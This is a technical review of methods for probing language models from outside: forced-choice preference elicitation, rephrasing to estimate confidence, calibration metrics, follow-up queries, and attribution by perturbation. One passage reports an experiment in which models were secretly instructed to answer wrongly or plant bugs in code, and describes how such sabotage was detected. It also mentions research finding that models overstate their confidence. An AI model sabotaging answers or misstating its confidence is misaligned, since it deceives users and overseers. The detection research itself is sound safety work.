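A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" gets an answer even if the model would otherwise decline to rank the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply that they preferred both options equally or that the answer depended on the circumstances. Asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral replies in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model may choose indifference.

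The Thurstone model can represent indifference. It predicts a 50% probability for two options with equal utilities, and averaging over both orders assigns that value to pairs where the model's choice flips with the order. A neutral reply also doesn't prove that the two utilities are equal. "It depends" is a third option with its own score, and training may have raised that score on sensitive questions. A model could answer "it depends" every time it is allowed to, and still pick the same option in both orders when it has to choose.

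Both results can therefore be correct. A forced choice shows which option a model favors when the prompt allows no other answer, but not whether the model would express that preference in ordinary use. A user who wants to know both has to run the prompt with and without the forced choice and report how often the model gives the neutral reply.

### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with altered punctuation, different labels and different phrasings of the question. They also put long extracts from software projects before the question. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

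Khan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about answers to opinion surveys. They gave five models 180 questions with four-point scales, reversed the order of the scale, and switched between numbered and written answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries where people had answered the same questions.

These findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. In a list that includes both a kayak and the end of civilisation, some gaps between options are so large that the correlation stays high even if many close pairs change places. Survey answers are often close calls, where a small shift changes the result.

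The portfolio study shows both effects within one task. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings on the seven open models, and all of them stayed risk-averse. For Gemma 4, β ranged from 0.0044 to 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with the figures in a compact table.

According to the fitted formula, Llama 3.1 8B under the original wording would prefer a portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation to one with a 10% return and a 35% standard deviation. With the table, it would prefer the second portfolio, but ignoring the effect of position, it would pick the favoured portfolio only about 55% of the time with the original wording and 52% with the table. Wording can reverse a preference this weak without visibly affecting strong ones.

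### Do better options win more often?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list provides little information about new cases. They took events from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks with a second model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, split equally between the two orders, which took about 420,000 calls. A stronger version should win at least as often as a weaker one against the same alternative.

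| Model | Curves with no drop, reasoning off | Curves with no drop, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because a single drop in the six steps from weakest to strongest counts as a failure. If drops occurred independently, a pass rate of 25.3% would mean a drop at about 20% of steps, and 74.3% would mean one at about 5%. The models may therefore order most steps correctly and still fail on many curves.

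The test is also too lenient, because a model that always picked the first option would produce a win rate of exactly 50% at every step, never show a drop, and score 100%. Pass rates alone therefore don't measure coherence, and a fair comparison between models also needs to include how much the win rate rises from the weakest version to the strongest. Even so, none of these models passed nearly every time, as a model with one fixed utility function and wide margins would.

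Reasoning improved results in this study, but Buchanan and Foster found stronger position effects when small models explained their choices. The two studies tested different models and measured different failures, so neither shows how reasoning affects such choices in general.

### Are the sizes of utilities meaningful?

Some conclusions depend on how far apart the options are in utility, as well as on their order. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of a good and used it to calculate exchange rates between goods. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although they note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

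The unknown scale of the utilities cancels out of this calculation, but errors in their relative sizes don't. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility gap of 1.15. Lowering or raising that gap by 0.3 would change the rate to 5.5 or 18 to one.

Numerical judgments also appear less consistent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for figures such as how much a person with stated tastes would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this doesn't directly contradict the forced-choice results. It does agree with Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their strength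 changes with the menu of options. There is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o's choices rank lives in one country above lives in another than that the rate is ten to one.

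## Rephrasing the prompt to measure how firmly an answer is held

A change of wording can reverse a weak preference while leaving a strong one intact. A user can therefore reword a question several times and treat the stability of the answer as a sign of how large the margin is. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, turned this into a method for models that return only text:

1. Have a model write several versions of the question that keep its meaning.
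2. Ask each version under greedy decoding and record the answers.
3. Take the most common answer as the prediction, and the share of versions that returned it as the confidence.

If the model answers A to six of ten versions of the question in the running example, B to three and C to one, the prediction is A with a confidence of 0.6. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the same count with five templates, so its confidence is always a multiple of 0.2.

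Yang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model rewrite each question. The copy saw only the question, and the answer options stayed the same. They tried four instructions. "Reword" replaces words with synonyms, "rephrase" also changes the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the question, and "expansion" adds detail or context. All four are meant to preserve the meaning, unlike deleting parts of a prompt to find out what the answer depends on.

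### Three ways to score a confidence

Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The user groups answers with similar confidence, finds each group's gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 answers have a confidence of about 0.8 and 60 are correct, that group's gap is about 0.2.

The Brier score is the squared difference between each option's stated probability and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), summed over the options. In the running example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 score 0.365 if A is correct and 1.265 if D is. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, so a forecaster can't improve it by exaggerating.

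AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right from wrong, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Only the ranking matters, so halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged.

A good result on one measure doesn't rule out a bad one on another. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a confidence of 0.7, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5.

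### Why agreement can equal the hidden probability

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and the margin of A over B is m. Rephrasing the question changes the margin to m + e, where e is random. Greedy decoding returns A when m + e is above zero, so the share of rephrasings that return A is

P(e > -m) = 1 - F(-m)

where F(x) is the probability that e is at most x. Yang and colleagues assume that e follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. This is a bell-shaped distribution with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, and its F is

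F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)) = sigma(x)

The distribution is symmetric, so 1 - F(-m) equals F(m), and the agreement rate is sigma(m). Softmax with two candidates also gives A a probability of sigma(m). The agreement rate therefore equals the hidden probability, even though each answer is deterministic. For A against B in the running example, m is 0.51 and both quantities are 0.625.

More precisely, m is the margin at the average of the rephrasings' internal representations. If the rephrasings shift the margin in one direction, m differs from the margin for the original wording.

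### The scale of the noise is not identified

Nothing forces the noise to have a scale of 1. With a scale of s, the agreement rate becomes sigma(m/s):

| Noise scale s | Margin 0.26 | Margin 0.51 | Margin 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.885 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.735 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 0.563 | 0.625 |

At s = 2, A wins against B about 56% of the time, the same rate as with half the margin at s = 1. A user who sees only agreement rates can't distinguish these cases, however many rephrasings they try. The scale s has the same effect here as an unknown temperature in random sampling.

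If s is the same for every question, the log odds of the agreement rates are proportional to the margins. The user can then rank questions by margin, and AUROC doesn't depend on s. If s varies, because some questions are easier to reword drastically than others, even the ranking can be wrong.

A user could find s by adding a known bias b to A's logit. This would change the agreement rate to sigma((m + b)/s), raising its log odds by b/s. But a user who can set a bias under greedy decoding can already measure the margin by binary search. With labelled questions, the user could instead multiply all the log odds by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy. This would improve calibration but wouldn't reveal s, because the constant also corrects for any overconfidence in the model's own probabilities.

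### The link to random sampling

The logistic distribution appears here because of the equivalence between softmax sampling and picking the highest logit after adding Gumbel noise.

At temperature 1, the proof takes a few lines. Draw a random waiting time E_i for each token from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then -log(E_i) is Gumbel noise, and the token with the highest z_i - log(E_i) is also the one with the lowest E_i × exp(-z_i). That product is the waiting time for an event that happens at a rate of exp(z_i). Among independent events of this kind, the chance that event i comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

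exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

This is the softmax formula. In the running example, the rates are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so A comes first 50% of the time.

The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, which is the noise Yang and colleagues assume. In their model, rephrasing supplies the randomness that greedy decoding leaves out. For four answers to appear in the right proportions, the noise would have to act like a separate Gumbel draw added to each logit. Yang and colleagues prove their result only for two answers, but expect it to be a useful guide when two answers are much more probable than the rest.

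If the service also samples at random, the sampling noise adds to the noise from rephrasing. Yang and colleagues approximate the combined scale as the square root of the sum of the two squared scales. If each scale is 1, the combined scale is 1.41, and A beats B about 59% of the time instead of 62.5%. Reasoning models that don't offer greedy decoding also have both kinds of noise, but their sampling noise comes partly from the hidden reasoning and its scale is unknown.

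For this case, Yang and colleagues also give the formula 0.5 + (p - 0.5)/s, where p is the hidden probability. It is accurate only when p is near 0.5. For p = 0.97 and s = 2, it gives 0.735, while the correct value, sigma(m/s), is 0.85.

### Results on three small models

Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, with ten rephrasings per question. The baseline was a single greedy answer with a confidence of 100%. They also calculated confidence from the true logits of the answer options.

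| Model and questions | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | Always 100% | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.5 |
| | True logits | 0.742 | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| | Expansion | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | Always 100% | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.5 |
| | True logits | 0.866 | 0.128 | 0.264 | 0.818 |
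| | Reword | 0.753 | 0.045 | 0.297 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-13B, OpenBookQA | Always 100% | 0.418 | 0.582 | 1.165 | 0.5 |
| | True logits | 0.418 | 0.168 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| | Rephrase | 0.428 | 0.095 | 0.729 | 0.730 |

The baseline, which gives every answer a confidence of 100%, is easy to beat because its scores depend only on accuracy. If 74.2% of answers are correct, its calibration error is 0.258 and its Brier score is about twice that. A user who knew the accuracy could instead give each greedy answer a confidence of 0.742 and split the rest evenly among the other options. On four-option questions, this would give a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.43 without any rephrasing, which is better than expansion's Brier score of 0.509.

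But such a user couldn't tell which answers to check, because the AUROC would still be 0.5. Expansion raised the AUROC to 0.847 but made the model much less accurate. Out of 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B would get 742 right with the original wording and 602 with expansion. The Brier score, which reflects both effects, barely changed on ARC-Challenge and got worse on ARC-Easy.

Some of the rise in AUROC may also come from detecting errors that rephrasing caused. When a rephrasing garbles the question, the answers tend to vary more, so low agreement correctly flags a wrong answer that the original question might not have produced.

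A user can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the greedy answer to the original question and using the rephrasings only to measure confidence. Yang and colleagues scored the most common answer across the rephrasings instead, so their results don't show how well this would work.

For the two Llama models, rephrasing improved the Brier score on every question set, mostly because the baseline was poor. Llama-2-7B's best Brier scores on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA were 0.778 and 0.775, which are worse than the 0.75 it would get by always giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

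### Did rephrasing recover the true probabilities?

Yang and colleagues conclude that rephrasing works as well as access to the logits. Rephrasing had a higher AUROC than the true logits in all nine combinations of model and question set, and a lower calibration error in eight, but the logits had a better Brier score in seven. The comparison slightly favours rephrasing, because they used whichever of the four instructions had the best Brier score for each combination.

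The two methods can have similar overall scores while assigning different probabilities to the same answer, and the Mistral-7B results suggest that they do. On ARC-Challenge, confidence from the model's true logits had nearly the same calibration error as a constant confidence of 100%, so the average hidden probability was probably close to 0.99. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the average agreement rate under expansion was at most 0.735 (an accuracy of 0.602 plus a calibration error of 0.133).

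If rephrasing had recovered the hidden probabilities for the original wording, its estimates would have been just as overconfident. They were better calibrated, which is evidence against reading the derivation literally. Either the noise had a scale well above 1 or the rephrasings reduced the average margin. If the scale alone explained the drop from 0.99 to 0.735, s would have to be about 4.5 in the two-answer formula.

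Yang and colleagues checked the shape of the noise using 100 samples with Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge and the expansion method of rephrasing. They found it approximately logistic, but acknowledge that its variance is generally unknown. They attribute the improved calibration to extra noise, which pulls an overconfident model's probabilities towards 50%, much as a higher temperature does. This explains the results better than the idea that rephrasing recovers the hidden probabilities exactly.

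### When the assumptions fail

Rephrasing can change what a question means, so a model that then changes its answer may be right to do so. One of the original questions was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva. Mistral-7B expanded this to which organ or region starts these changes "through enzyme secretion". That wording points towards the two wrong options that begin with "Enzymes". Llama-2-13B expanded it to which part has the most significant influence on breaking down food, leaving out which comes first.

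The noise may also have a non-zero mean. If rephrasing shifts the margin by μ on average, the agreement rate becomes sigma((m + μ)/s). In the running example, a shift of -0.6 with s = 1 lowers A's rate against B from 62.5% to 48%, so B becomes the more common answer. The user can't separate μ from m by counting answers. Checking the rephrasings by hand, or getting them from several different models, would reduce the risk of a shift but not measure it.

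Yang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that adds a hint favouring a randomly chosen option, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is". Such a hint influences the answer much more directly than a synonym does. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell to 0.593, similar to the accuracy with expansion, but the AUROC was only 0.695.

Ten rephrasings give a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If the true rate of agreement on A is 62.5%, the estimate from ten independent rephrasings has a standard error of 15 percentage points. B would get more answers than A in 13% of such sets of ten, and the two would tie in 18%. Even ten identical answers are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Nearly identical rephrasings provide even less information.

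Taking whichever answer is more common after counting also overstates how firmly it is held. If A and B are equally likely, the more common of the two gets 62% of ten answers on average. That is almost the same as A's true rate against B in the running example, so a user could mistake an even split for a slight preference. Choosing the answer in advance, by asking the original question first, avoids this error.

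Using more rephrasings reduces random error but can't correct for rephrasings that change the prompt's meaning. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, calibration error and AUROC improved as the number of rephrasings grew, but accuracy fell slightly. The Brier score was best at about five rephrasings.

Finally, a model can hold a wrong answer firmly. If the wrong answer has a margin of 10 and the noise has a scale of 1, the model returns it for about 99.995% of rephrasings. Agreement then measures the margin correctly, but the margin doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models often overstate their confidence and that reinforcement learning can make this worse.

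### What work on other models finds

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked whether a fixed number of random samples is more informative when spread over several wordings. They took 12 samples per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six, and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty:

| Model | Questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
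|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording the prompt hardly helped the base model but clearly helped the chat version, which developers had trained further on human feedback. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more sensitive to exact wording.

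They checked this by splitting the variance of the answers into variance within each wording and variance between wordings. With two wordings and six samples of each, about 17% of the variance would fall between wordings by chance, even for a model unaffected by wording. The between-wording share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions.

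Cox and colleagues also report that spreading the samples over six paraphrases improved AUROC without reducing accuracy, compared with using a single, randomly chosen paraphrase. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues. Any damage from paraphrasing would affect both sides of the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether paraphrases are as accurate as the original question.

Rephrasing helps less with newer models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini on three sets of open questions. One method they evaluated, SPUQ, samples one answer to the original question and one to each of four rewrites. Wang and Zhang used the resulting confidence to judge a separate, nearly deterministic answer, so rewording couldn't reduce that answer's accuracy.

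SPUQ had an average AUROC of 0.776, sixth among 11 methods that compare several sampled answers. The best method, which uses repeated answers to the same question, averaged 0.783. For GPT-5 mini, SPUQ came first on two of the three sets. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which measures the variety of questions that lead to similar answers, had the lowest average AUROC of the 11, at 0.756, but also the lowest average calibration error.

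A method that uses less compute did almost as well. Wang and Zhang asked a model to list several possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. A single reply gave an average AUROC of 0.771, and averaging five such replies raised it to 0.825.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, left the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. Before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added that many tourists had visited an ancient castle. They took 30 answers with and without such sentences and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. The table gives average AUROCs over 16 models:

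| Benchmark | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Added neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

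Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeating the same prompt on all six. On the statistics questions it was barely better than chance, and on SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.411, which suggests that models often gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question.

Adding neutral sentences avoids rewriting the question, but the resulting score compares the answer distributions with and without the extra sentence, which doesn't measure how firmly the model holds an answer. A model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in both cases gets a perfect score, even though it answers A only half of the time.

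Together, these studies suggest that on recent models, rephrasing is about as informative as agreement among random samples, and that the larger gains reported in 2024 and 2025 depended on older models and weak baselines. Rephrasing is still useful for detecting answers that are stable under one wording but not under others, which a user can't find by repeating the original prompt.

### Predicting correctness from follow-up questions

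Another approach keeps the original question and answer and asks the model about them. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used about 50 yes-or-no follow-ups, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?". The probability of "yes" for each follow-up becomes one number, z_j, in a prediction formula:

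P(answer is correct) = sigma(β_0 + β_1 z_1 + ... + β_d z_d)

The weights β are fitted on questions with known answers. A follow-up can be useful even if the model's reply to it isn't truthful. If a model says "yes" more often after wrong answers, the fit gives that follow-up a negative weight.

| Task | Model | One question about confidence | Spread of meanings in repeated answers | All follow-ups |
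|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-3.5 | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o mini | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.792 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Asking only whether the model was confident in its answer predicted correctness about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. The full set did better than every alternative in these four tests. On open questions, it often beat predictors trained on the model's internal activations. But the comparison with repeated answers is uneven, because the follow-up method needs labelled examples to train on and measuring the spread of answers does not.

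The method works best with logprobs. Without them, the user must estimate each probability of "yes" from k random replies. Sam and colleagues show that the error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + √n/k for n labelled questions, so k has to grow faster than √n for the error to vanish. In practice, they find that a limited number of samples works about as well as the true probabilities. Even so, taking ten samples for each of 50 follow-ups requires 500 replies per answer.

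The same probabilities can reveal a change to the model. Sam and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini hidden instructions to answer reading questions incorrectly or to put bugs in code. A predictor trained on the follow-ups distinguished the altered models from normal ones with 87% and 93% accuracy on the reading questions, and 99% and 100% on code. The predictor needs training examples from both normal and altered models, so these figures don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar instruction.

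### Checking calibration with one query per question

The earlier test used a logit bias under greedy decoding to check whether A is three times as probable as B, and it works for any threshold. If A and B are the only possible answers, a bias of -log(t/(1 - t)) on A tests whether A's probability is at least t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* shows how to estimate a Brier score from one such test result per question.

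The user picks t at random between 0 and 1 for each question. If A is correct, the question scores 2(1 - t) when the model returns B and 0 when it returns A. If B is correct, it scores 2t when the model returns A and 0 otherwise. Suppose A is correct and has a hidden probability of 0.625. A threshold of 0.5 returns A and scores 0, and a threshold of 0.8 returns B and scores 0.4. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is

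integral from 0.625 to 1 of 2(1 - t) dt = (1 - 0.625)^2 = 0.14

which is the squared error of A's probability. (This version of the Brier score counts only one of the two answers, so it runs from 0 to 1.) A single question's score is very noisy, but the average over many questions is unbiased. With 1,000 questions, the random thresholds add a standard error of at most 0.018.

Calibration error is harder to estimate because the questions must be split among several thresholds. According to the paper's upper bounds, cutting the squared error of the estimate by a factor of ten takes about 316 times as many questions, compared with 32 times as many if the probabilities are visible.

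A user can also use the same answers to correct the model's confidence. In tests with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers used 1,024 labelled questions to find the temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy. With one query per question, they achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with the true probabilities. Extracting logits by repeated search gave similar results but took five or six queries per question. The user can then sample from the model at that temperature, if the service allows setting it.

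Unlike rephrasing, this method adds a known amount to the margin, so it has no unknown noise scale. But it requires labelled questions with two-way answers, so the researchers had to split each four-option question into four. It also measures calibration over a whole set of questions, so it can't show how firmly the model holds any particular answer.

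## Changing parts of the prompt to find what the answer depends on

Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning shows how stable the answer is. To find out which information in the prompt the answer depends on, a user has to change the content, for instance by deleting a sentence and asking again. When researchers do this systematically and score each part of the prompt by its effect on the answer, they call it attribution by perturbation.

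The parts, or units, can be words, sentences or whole documents. Let X be the full set of n units and S the units that one version of the prompt keeps. A function v(S) turns the model's output for that version into a number. If the user can see the model's probabilities, v is usually the log-probability of the original answer. If the user can see only text, the simplest choice is to set v to 1 when the model still gives the original answer and 0 when it doesn't.

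### Three ways to score the units

Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn:

score_i = v(X) - v(X without i)

Deleting each of the n parts of the prompt in turn takes n + 1 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. *AttriBoT* (2024), which speeds up the method for long prompts, notes that the method can still take far more computation than generating the answer did.

LIME deletes several units at once, in many different combinations, and fits a linear formula to the results:

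v(S) ≈ w_0 + w_1 z_1 + ... + w_n z_n

Here z_i is 1 if the prompt includes unit i and 0 if not, and the fitted weight w_i is the unit's score. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original prompt, so it describes the model's behaviour only near that prompt. The user chooses the number of queries. LIME's default is several thousand, but *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used ten queries per unit and deleted at most three units at a time.

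Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A unit's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the user could add the units to an empty prompt:

φ_i = sum over S without i of [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) - v(S)]

The Shapley values add up to v(X) - v(empty prompt), so they divide the total effect exactly among the units. Calculating them requires a query for every possible subset of units. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) also describes a version that needs fewer queries, which calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring units and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt.

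| Method | Queries | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Linear fit, ten versions per unit | 10n | 100 | 200 |
| Shapley, window of three units | 8(n - 2) | 64 | 144 |
| Shapley, all subsets | 2^n | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The last row assumes that the user stores each result and reuses it. Naudot and colleagues point out that this also affects accuracy if the model samples at random. The same subset appears in several differences, and if each appearance uses a new random result, the values no longer add up to the total. Storing one result per subset makes them add up again but hides the randomness, and chance can still give an irrelevant sentence a nonzero value.

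### What a deterministic decoder hides

Suppose the prompt in the running example contains three sentences that favour A over B. They add 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 to A's margin, which is 0.51 with all three present. Deleting only the first leaves a margin of 0.21 and deleting only the second leaves 0.11, so greedy decoding returns A both times. Deleting only the third lowers the margin to −0.09, which changes the answer.

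| | Effect on the margin | Share of the total | Leave-one-out, text only | Shapley value, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.30 | 23% | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.40 | 31% | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.60 | 46% | 1 | 2/3 |

The Shapley calculation gives the first two sentences some credit because it includes the version with both removed, where B wins by 0.19. But it can't show that the second matters more than the first, because removing either one alone leads to the same answer, whether or not the third is present. If A's margin were 3 instead of 0.51, the model would return A even with all three sentences removed, and every score would be zero.

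A user who can set a logit bias under greedy decoding avoids this problem. They measure the margin by binary search on the bias, first for the full prompt and then after each deletion. Each search takes about ten queries, so about 40 queries give all three effects to within about 0.01. With a reasoning model that samples at random, the user has to estimate the answer's probability for each version of the prompt from repeated samples, which multiplies all the query counts above.

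### When two sentences contain the same information

Suppose two sentences each contain the fact the model needs to answer A. It returns A if the prompt includes either one, and something else if it includes neither. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 1 - 1 = 0, as if neither mattered. The Shapley formula with n = 2 gives the first sentence

1/2 × [v(first only) - v(neither)] + 1/2 × [v(both) - v(second only)] = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

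and the second sentence gets the same. A linear fit to the four versions also gives each a weight of 1/2.

Now suppose the model needs both sentences, because each contains half of the fact. Deleting either one changes the answer, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley values are again 1/2 each.

| | Either sentence is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
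| Shapley | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

*TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs to passages in long prompts, treats these as separate cases and proves that Shapley values are positive for the relevant passages in both. But the Shapley values alone don't show which case applies. Running every subset also gives the leave-one-out results, and the two sets of scores together distinguish the cases.

Text supplied by a search system is often redundant because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026).

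### Getting a graded score from text

If the output is longer than a word or two, the user can measure how much it changes instead of only whether it changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare several ways to score the change. The user can also run an open model on the same prompts and read its probabilities.

| Substitute for v | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the new and original outputs | How far the overall meaning moved, according to the embedding model |
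| BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two outputs by their meaning in context | How closely the two texts correspond, token by token |
| BARTScore, the average log-probability that a second model gives the original output when its input is the new output | How easily the second model can get from the new text to the original |
| Entailment score from a model trained to judge whether one text implies another | Whether the new output follows from the original, according to that model |
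| An open model's probability of the original answer, before and after the deletion | What the open model's answer depends on |

None of these is the original model's own probability. If a deletion lowers A's probability from 0.97 to 0.51, greedy decoding still returns A, and the first four scores register no change. They can also exaggerate a small change if the deletion only reverses a near-tie early in a long answer. Repeating the unaltered prompt a few times shows how much the output varies without any deletion.

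For a one-letter answer, similarity adds almost nothing, because the only possible observation is still that A became B.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the queries with training. A surrogate learns from a model's past outputs to distinguish response sentences that belong with a prompt from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen response sentence. After training, the method needs no queries to the original model. The researchers describe the result as observational, not causal, because two sentences can fit together by sharing a topic even if the model would have written the second without the first.

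### How well do the substitutes match true probabilities?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated attributions from true log-probabilities and from the text-only scores. When a 306-million-parameter model summarized news, attributions from a score similar to BARTScore had a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with those from log-probabilities. When a 770-million-parameter model answered questions about a paragraph, the similarity was about 0.78. Compared with that score, BERTScore gave a ranking of the units closer to the log-probability ranking on the summaries and about equally close on the questions. Both models are tiny by current standards.

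The paper also reports that 88 machine-learning practitioners preferred explanations of summaries based on BERTScore to those based on log-probabilities by about two to one. It suggests that explanations may sometimes lose nothing when only the model's text is available. However, the participants saw only highlighted text, so their preference shows which explanation looked more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the study measured perception.

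For larger models, the best evidence is about using open models as substitutes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log odds of the answer, using logprobs from the services that offered them. Then they calculated r^2, the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results explain.

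The median r^2 between two models was 0.718 for the log odds but only 0.451 for the effects of deletions. Repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.913, and shuffling the effects gave 0.175, so the agreement between models on deletions is real but moderate. It fell to 0.168 for deletions of single words. An open model may therefore give the same answers as a closed one but depend on different sentences in the prompt.

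Qwen 2.5-14B worked better as a stand-in for GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported the answer. On the third of prompts where this support was strongest, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict where it would succeed.

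*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about substitutes for agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Substitutes that reproduced an agent's actions less often sometimes identified the relevant sources better. But annotators decided which sources were relevant, so a substitute could score well by finding text that justifies an action, even if different text caused the agent to take it.

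### Do the highlighted parts control the answer?

The usual test of these scores is to delete the highest-scoring units together and measure how far the original answer's probability falls. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear formula to only 32 altered prompts per answer, and it consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and three other baselines on this test. When only one unit is deleted, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it measures the effect of deleting each unit directly.

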